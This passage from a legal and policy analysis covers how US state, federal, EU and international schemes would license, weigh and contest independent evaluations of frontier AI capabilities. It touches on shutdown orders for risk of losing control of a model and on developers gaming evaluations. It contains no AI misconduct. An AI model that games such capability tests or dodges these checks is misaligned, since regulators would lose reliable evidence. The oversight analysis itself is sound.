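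State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. An evaluator's finding could be an important part of that evidence, but it would not trigger a shutdown automatically. Officials would make the decision, and developers could challenge it in court.

A hacking score alone would rarely be enough for such an order, because California law defines a catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a cyberattack.

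The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature, whose members were due to return on 7 December, acts on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. His statement did not mention licensing evaluators.

### Connecticut, Illinois and other states

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a voluntary pilot programme in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state risk standards. Companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The phrase clearly implies more legal weight than an ordinary expert opinion has. Whether this support works as relevant evidence or as a presumption depends on how much the other side must do to overcome it.

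Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028 under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) calls the law the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the act does not name a body to designate them.

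The audit checks whether a developer is complying with its own safety framework, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The finding also depends on which test the developer chose. If the framework promises to restrict any model that scores at least 50% in the developer's own harness, the auditor may only need to confirm that the developer ran the test and followed the result.

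A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further and require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator's methods became obsolete. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

### The two federal proposals

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. The government's AI testing center, which the bill still calls CAISI, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. A common test protocol from the center could prevent many disagreements between evaluators, but the bill leaves it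 to be written later.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, also provides for two audits a year by IVOs that CAISI would license. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. Immunity might encourage evaluators to publish unwelcome findings without fearing an expensive lawsuit from a developer. But it would also protect an evaluator that carelessly used a token limit so low that a dangerous model appeared safe.

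Kalkar and colleagues mention another draft, which Anthropic floated to Congress. It would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a finding would have great legal importance because officials could not act without it, even if the evaluation had missed a real risk.

Neither the FRONTIER AI Act nor the Great American draft appears to have become law by December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which supporters would have to reintroduce them.

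The table compares the main laws and proposals. "None reported" means published summaries mention no requirement for ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, proficiency testing or agreement between evaluators.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Must developers be evaluated? | Effect of an evaluation | Any of the three required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; IVO criteria due in May 2027 | No | Relevant evidence | None |
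| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | No | No special effect reported | None reported; auditors list accreditations |
| California recommendations | Not law | Yes | Could support a shutdown order | None reported; state standards would refer to international ones |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted; pilot | No | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Yes | No automatic effect reported | None reported |
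| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced | Yes | No automatic effect reported | None reported; CAISI would develop standards |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | No automatic effect reported | None reported |

### How a judge would test a capability finding

Courts may face these questions before the new schemes are running. CalMatters reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks that its agents carried out. Evidence about what a model could do and what its developer knew might well matter in such a case.

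In federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony meets four requirements:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury decide the facts.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The expert used reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

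The last two requirements resemble PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied. Accreditation would therefore mainly help an evaluator show that it applied its method reliably.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed several factors for judges to consider when assessing whether expert testimony is reliable. It described the inquiry as flexible, so a weakness on one factor does not automatically exclude an expert. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must also assess the reliability of testimony from engineers and other technical experts, so an AI evaluator could not avoid scrutiny by calling its work engineering.

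| *Daubert* factor | What an evaluator could offer | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people can test the method, and have done so | A validation file and trials on models with known abilities | Few trials have known answers |
| Peer review and publication | A published description of the method | Outsiders cannot check private tasks |
| Known or potential error rate | The uncertainty of the score and a count of scoring mistakes | No proficiency test has compared results with correct answers |
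| Standards controlling the test | A fixed protocol and, in future, accreditation | Each laboratory may have its own protocol |
| General acceptance | The International Network's guidance | Evaluators still disagree about harnesses and elicitation |

The error rate is the hardest factor for an AI evaluator to satisfy. The imaginary cyber laboratory needs test items with known answers to measure how often it puts a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Its standard uncertainty of 2.4 points does not give that rate.

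Suppose a laboratory correctly classifies 20 test models as above or below a threshold. If its true error rate were 14%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. It would need 59 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 5%. The test models would also have to resemble the disputed model, because a laboratory could easily classify models that score 10% or 90% and still make frequent mistakes on those near 50%.

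A judge might admit the testimony despite these weaknesses and let the other side expose them through cross-examination. Courts have also accepted forensic methods whose error rates nobody had properly measured, so the lack of a well-measured error rate does not guarantee exclusion.

State courts follow their own rules on expert testimony. Illinois courts admit testimony based on a new scientific method only if the method is generally accepted in its field. California courts apply a similar test to new scientific techniques, and judges there can also exclude speculative expert opinions. An evaluator with an unusual but accurate way of eliciting capabilities might therefore find it easier to testify in a federal court than in Illinois.

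### Laboratory certificates in criminal trials

In a criminal trial, prosecutors usually cannot rely on a laboratory's certificate alone. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors tried to prove that a substance was cocaine with three sworn certificates from state analysts, who did not testify. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this violated the defendant's Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against him. The majority rejected the argument that neutral scientific testing should be exempt, because cross-examination can reveal an analyst's poor training, bad judgement or dishonesty.

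Prosecutors might charge an executive with lying to a regulator about a model's hacking ability and offer as evidence an accredited evaluator's certificate that the model scored 55%. If the executive invoked the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses, someone with personal knowledge of the test would have to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that an analyst who had not performed or observed a test could not present the original analyst's certified results.

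The prosecution might need testimony from more than one person about an AI evaluation, because one engineer may build the harness, a second may run it and a third may review the transcripts. Small evaluators also often lose staff. The laboratory should therefore record who made each judgement, and prosecutors should find out early whether those people can testify.

Several federal appeals courts have held that data produced by a machine without human input are not a witness's statement. A log of the commands an agent ran might be admitted on that basis, but an engineer's written conclusion would not. Grades from a judge model are harder to classify because software produces them by applying criteria that a person wrote.

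The confrontation right protects defendants in criminal cases, so it does not apply when a hospital sues a developer. A court can still exclude a written report as hearsay (a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true). In federal civil cases, the hearsay rule has an exception for factual findings from legally authorised government investigations, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. A report from the US government's testing center might qualify, but a private evaluator would usually have to send a witness.

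### Two designated evaluators and one threshold

Suppose there is in force the invented law on models that can complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Before releasing a model, a developer hires evaluator A, which reports a score of 46%. The developer releases the model without restrictions, and criminals use it to attack a hospital. The hospital sues and hires evaluator B, which tests the same checkpoint on the same 100 tasks and reports 55%. Both evaluators are designated IVOs, and each reports a standard uncertainty of 2.4 percentage points.

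Each expert could honestly give the court a confident answer. If scores follow a normal distribution and there was no prior reason to favour any particular success rate, the chance that the true rate is at least 50% is about 5% given A's result and 98% given B's.

If the court averaged the scores, the result would be 50.5%, with an uncertainty of 1.7 points, which implies a 62% chance that the model is above the threshold. That would satisfy the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" but fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It would probably also be too weak for a shutdown order that requires compelling evidence.

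Averaging would be a mistake here, though. The 9-point gap has a standard uncertainty of 3.4 points, so two tests of the same thing would differ by that much less than 1% of the time. The evaluators have probably measured different things. Suppose A used its standard harness, while B's engineers spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools.

Rule 702 might not help the judge choose between them, because it allows experts who use competing methods to testify in the same case as long as each method is reliable enough. A federal judge could appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 to run both harnesses. If that expert got 46% with A's harness and 54% with B's, the dispute about measurement would be mostly settled. The judge would still have to decide whether a model "can" complete a task if it succeeds only with B's better harness.

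The laws and proposals would each leave part of this dispute open:

- *SB 813* would make the fact of A's audit relevant if the audit followed a standard the agency had identified, and the same would be true of B's. The law gives no method for choosing between two designated evaluators.
- *AB 1405* would help the court obtain the supporting documents if these tests counted as covered audits. It sets no rule for how much elicitation an evaluator must attempt.
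- *HB 5222* might give the developer evidentiary support if A were an approved IVO in Connecticut. It is unclear whether a contrary finding from another approved IVO would cancel that support.
- *SB 315* would have an auditor check whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework specified A's harness, the developer could pass its audit even though B's score was above the legal line.
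- *The FRONTIER AI Act* could prevent the dispute if the future federal standards fixed the harness and the decision rule. A licence for both evaluators would not do so.
- *The Great American AI Act* would stop the hospital from suing A over a careless test, unless A had committed wilful misconduct. It does not appear to say whose score should prevail.
- *California's recommendations* would give regulators both unredacted reports. If the state had assigned A, the hospital could no longer say that the developer had chosen a lenient evaluator, but the scores would still conflict.

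If a regulator had instead restricted the model and the developer had challenged the decision, a federal court would normally ask whether the agency had considered the important evidence and explained its choice, rather than decide for itself which score was better. The agency would have a weak case if it had relied on B's 55% and ignored A's 46%. The agency would have a good chance of winning if it had compared the logs and explained why the law covered what a model could do with a better harness.

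Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel of one or more IVOs that took no part in the original evaluation. They adapted the idea from the UK's financial regulator, which can require an independent expert to review a firm. The panel could run the crossed test with both harnesses much sooner than a court could arrange it. The panel should be allowed to report that the evidence is insufficient, which Kalkar and colleagues consider a valid finding. The legislature would then have to say whether a developer may release a model while the result is undetermined.

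## Legal weight in the European Union and recognition across borders

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can therefore order its own test if it has two conflicting scores for a model. A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which companies use for sensitive purposes such as ranking job applicants. Accreditation matters most in that part, which relies on technical standards and certifiers.

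### Standards and certifiers for high-risk systems

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements are broad, so the Commission asks European standards bodies to write detailed versions, called harmonised standards. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements unless somebody shows otherwise. The closest legal effect in American law is a rebuttable presumption.

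The presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard deals with accuracy but not with resistance to hacking, a company that follows it has to show separately that its system resists hacking.

Most developers of high-risk systems, including those whose software ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. Some need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products and has reported to the Commission. These include makers of many medical devices that contain AI, and companies that sell face-recognition software without having fully applied harmonised standards.

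EU Regulation 765/2008 allows each member state at most one national accreditation body, such as Cofrac in France. An organisation that wants to become a notified body submits its accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is the usual evidence of competence but isn't strictly required, so an organisation without a certificate can submit other documents instead.

A notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU, even if the body missed a serious fault. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. The AI Act is stricter in that a notified body must run its own tests if it is not satisfied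 with the developer's. Lawmakers have postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, so few people have seen how well this works for AI.

### The Commission's own tests of general-purpose models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The article also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for choosing experts (European Commission, *Article 92*). Those rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

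An expert must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers and be able to work accurately and objectively. The Commission can choose a member of its scientific panel, somebody who has answered a public call, or a contractor hired through ordinary procurement. In judging independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

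The rules do not automatically disqualify an evaluator with such a contract, which is probably sensible. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all recently worked under agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. If the Commission excluded everyone in that position, it would lose many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models.

The rules do not require evaluators to be accredited or to pass a proficiency test, and they do not require a second laboratory to repeat a result before the Commission acts on it. The Commission could add any of these requirements to the selection criteria in its public calls.

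The rules on access are much stronger. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it, including everything the developer's own employees can use. It can set a minimum speed so that the developer cannot spoil a test with rate limits. It can also make the developer turn off logging, which prevents the developer from watching the test and learning the questions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, had argued in comments on the draft that limited access weakens the rigour of evaluations and confidence in their findings.

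It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published a decision based on an Article 92 evaluation, but it could have started an evaluation privately.

### How a developer can contest a finding

Under the AI Act, no capability test score automatically restricts a model. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses may face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

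The developer's first chance to object is to submit reasons why the expert lacks the necessary skill or independence. The Commission may end the expert's appointment on that basis only if the reasons "manifestly and unequivocally" prove it.

The next chance comes if the Commission plans a fine. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The minimum is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs. The developer already has the model and a working harness, which saves time, and it can ask for an extension.

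To answer the Commission's findings properly, the developer needs the tester's transcripts and code. It can see every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted, but cannot show it to the company. This access does not cover the Commission's internal documents. If the Commission treated an expert's transcripts as internal, and had turned off the developer's logging, the developer would have no record of the test. The rules leave unclear whether the Commission may treat transcripts this way, but a fair procedure would put them in the file.

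A model might score 55% on a hacking test run by the Commission's expert after the developer had reported 46%. With employee-level access, the expert could run the developer's harness to find out how much of the gap came from the software. American evaluators would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to do the same. The Commission would still have to argue that a model with this score poses a systemic risk, because the Act sets no threshold for hacking scores.

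If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The developer may therefore have to comply before arguing its case. The Commission needs an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, so a worrying score would not be enough without an argument about which duty the developer had breached.

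Finally, the developer can go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Judges generally leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that they must establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it includes everything relevant. A score that the expert could not reproduce, or a report that left out the developer's contrary result, would be vulnerable under that test.

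These disputes could arise long after the evaluation. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total (longer if a court case is pending). Nobody could repeat the test by then unless somebody had kept the checkpoint, the tasks and the software.

### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

Developers will probably arrange most tests under the Act themselves. To show that they comply, they can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drew up in 2025 with the Commission's support. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Following a harmonised standard for general-purpose models would, but none appears to exist yet.

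Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators but could not find any. The second exception may be hard to check, because a developer could also fail to find evaluators by offering poor terms.

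The Code describes qualified evaluators as people with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, but it does not require them to be accredited. It also asks for evaluations that others can reproduce. A successful repetition by a third party is one way to show this, though developers can rely on other evidence instead.

These descriptions leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The European Commission has said that its AI Office is working with experts on requirements for these evaluators' independence and qualifications. It kept that work separate from the rules on its own Article 92 experts, so the EU could end up with two standards for people who do almost the same job.

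*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries or territories that host no leading developer. The United States and China were excluded. In this sample, only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find. Many governments would therefore have no legal use for a foreign evaluator's report even if they trusted it.

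### How an accredited report crosses a border

In other fields, a laboratory can test a product once and use the report in many countries. A system called mutual recognition makes this possible:

1. A national accreditation body assesses the laboratory and lists the tests it can perform.
2. Accreditors from other countries assess that accreditation body. In May 2024, for example, six evaluators from Egypt, Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and South Africa spent five days assessing Dubai's accreditor, according to ILAC's *EIAC update*. The review included its work under ISO/IEC 17025.
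3. If the review goes well, the accreditation body can sign a regional arrangement, which a worldwide one recognises. The United Arab Emirates' national accreditor joined the worldwide system through the Asia-Pacific arrangement, as MoIAT, the country's industry ministry, explains.
4. The laboratory can then put a shared mark on reports of tests within its scope.
5. A customer or regulator abroad sees the mark and can accept the report without ordering another test.

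ILAC used to run the worldwide arrangement for laboratories. It has combined with the International Accreditation Forum, which covered certifiers, to form Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. According to ILAC, the new organisation will have a single arrangement covering everything the two earlier ones covered. Laboratories can keep using the old marks during the transition.

UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but it also says, more cautiously, that accredited results "can" be accepted abroad. The arrangement is between accreditors. It gives regulators good reason to believe a foreign laboratory is as competent as a local one, but it does not oblige them to use the laboratory's reports.

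A duty to accept test results or certificates from another country has to come from law. Inside the EU, Regulation 765/2008 requires national authorities to accept certificates from accreditation bodies that have passed peer evaluation, along with the results of the laboratories those bodies accredit. Governments can also create a duty by treaty, as the EU and the United States did in 1998 for telecommunications equipment and several other products. The AI Act also allows a foreign organisation to do the work of a notified body for high-risk systems if it meets equivalent requirements and its country has an agreement with the EU.

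A regulator that must accept a report can still reach a conclusion the developer doesn't want. Suppose an accredited Korean laboratory reports that a model succeeded in 56% of attempts on 100 hacking tasks, and a Canadian regulator must recognise the result. The regulator could not insist on a new test merely because the laboratory is foreign. But it could decide that Canadian law concerns attacks on networks with human defenders, which the test did not include, or that 56% is below the Canadian limit.

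### Early attempts at recognition for AI

In 2025, Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced a plan for something similar. It would develop tests with the US institute, and a developer could then test a model once and share the results with a global network of institutes. Testing and sharing were both voluntary. The tests were to cover subjects like mathematics, reasoning and coding, so they would have revealed little about biological weapons.

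The plan included no accreditation and did not require any institute to accept the results. A developer could also test several models and share only the results it liked. It is unclear whether any institute ever received a result this way. The US institute changed its name and priorities a few months after the announcement, and Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. A regulator in another country would now have reason to doubt Scale's score for a model from Meta or a rival. The Commission must also consider shared ownership when it appoints an expert.

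Governments have since made broader promises. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement calling for independent evaluation before companies release advanced models. Representatives of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at the launch, according to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Jefferson Public Radio reports that Finland's foreign ministry later put the number of countries at nearly 30.

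The statement calls for governments to coordinate common standards, give every region access to "trusted evaluation", and explore an international institution that could "enable verification". It does not mention accreditation or commit any country to accept another's findings. It is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

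The absence of the United States matters most, because many of the leading developers are American. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in the same week that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States had a domestic one. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, was more hopeful and suggested that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest companies.

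In Paris on 9 November, six governments, including France, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to build a common framework for evaluation and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). They also recognised that the International Network, whose joint exercises had exposed many differences in method, could help make results more comparable.

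A common format would let a regulator see whether a foreign score came from the same checkpoint, harness and scoring rule as its own. This would be a useful first step, but the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) did not agree to rely on one another's scores. The Government of the Netherlands classifies the declaration as a "diplomatic statement".

### Dubai's proposal to recognise foreign certificates

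The most detailed recognition scheme for AI comes from the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own laws. The DIFC has had an accreditation and certification framework for AI systems that process personal data since 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*. In mid-2026 it consulted on a new regulation on both, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy* (2026). In November one of its advisory committees published a further proposal, the AI Adequacy Protocol.

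The protocol would sort systems into three risk tiers, according to Akin's *DIFC Proposes AI Adequacy Protocol Shaping AI Governance And Opens Stakeholder Survey* (2026). A system gets one to three points for each of four factors: how many people's data it uses, how much its decisions matter, how independently it acts and how sensitive the data are. After weighting, a total below 6 puts it in the lowest tier and a total of 10 or more puts it in the highest. Any system that automatically makes legally significant decisions also goes into the highest tier.

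A company with an EU CE marking (a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a result from Singapore's AI Verify programme could ask the DIFC to recognise it. An accredited certifier would compare the foreign requirements with Dubai's and assess only what was missing. Dubai's data protection commissioner would also keep a register that rates the compatibility of the EU, the UK, Singapore and some US states as high, moderate or low.

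I think partial recognition would suit AI evaluation well. A regulator could accept a foreign laboratory's score for a model and order extra tests only for what its own law adds, such as performance without safeguards. But the protocol is still a proposal, and it concerns personal data protection. The credentials it would recognise also provide little information about dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers only how a company manages AI.

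Singapore plans to accredit companies that test AI products for weaknesses. It announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and planned to launch it by September. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation would run the programme. The foundation is not Singapore's national accreditation body, so its approval alone would not get a tester's reports recognised under the worldwide arrangement.

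### What stands in the way

Recognition works for products such as diesel because laboratories in different countries use the same published method. AI evaluators mostly have no shared method. A foreign accreditor could confirm that a laboratory had run its own method competently, but the regulator would still receive a score from a test it did not know.

If regulators had to accept such scores anyway, developers would have more evaluators to choose from. In the earlier example, choosing the lowest-scoring of four honest evaluators lowered a model's expected score from 50% to about 45%. With ten evaluators in several countries, the expected score would fall to about 42%. Mutual recognition without a common method would therefore weaken the strictest country's rules, even if every laboratory were accredited.

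Secrecy makes it difficult to agree on a method. Evaluators such as SecureBio keep some tasks private, and publishing realistic tasks about biological weapons could help somebody build a weapon. Peer assessors already see customers' confidential records, so they could also inspect private tasks at the laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. A foreign regulator that had not seen the tasks would still have to trust the assessors' opinion that the tasks were relevant to its law.

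National security is harder to deal with because governments may not want even trusted foreigners to see the tests. If an institute finds that a model can break into military networks, it has reason to keep the method and perhaps the score secret. Access to models can also become a bargaining tool, as it did in the Trump administration's dealings with UK AISI. A British finding would be of little use to other countries if the institute could not test the version on sale.

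Evaluators' access to models is unequal for commercial reasons too. The Commission can now demand access similar to that of a developer's own employees, while a laboratory elsewhere may get a few days with a version that refuses dangerous requests. In that case, the laboratory's score could not replace the Commission's. Countries could agree to recognise a report only if it states what access the evaluator had and that access met a shared minimum, such as the first of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. Today that rule would exclude many pre-release tests by outside evaluators, because developers give them too little time.
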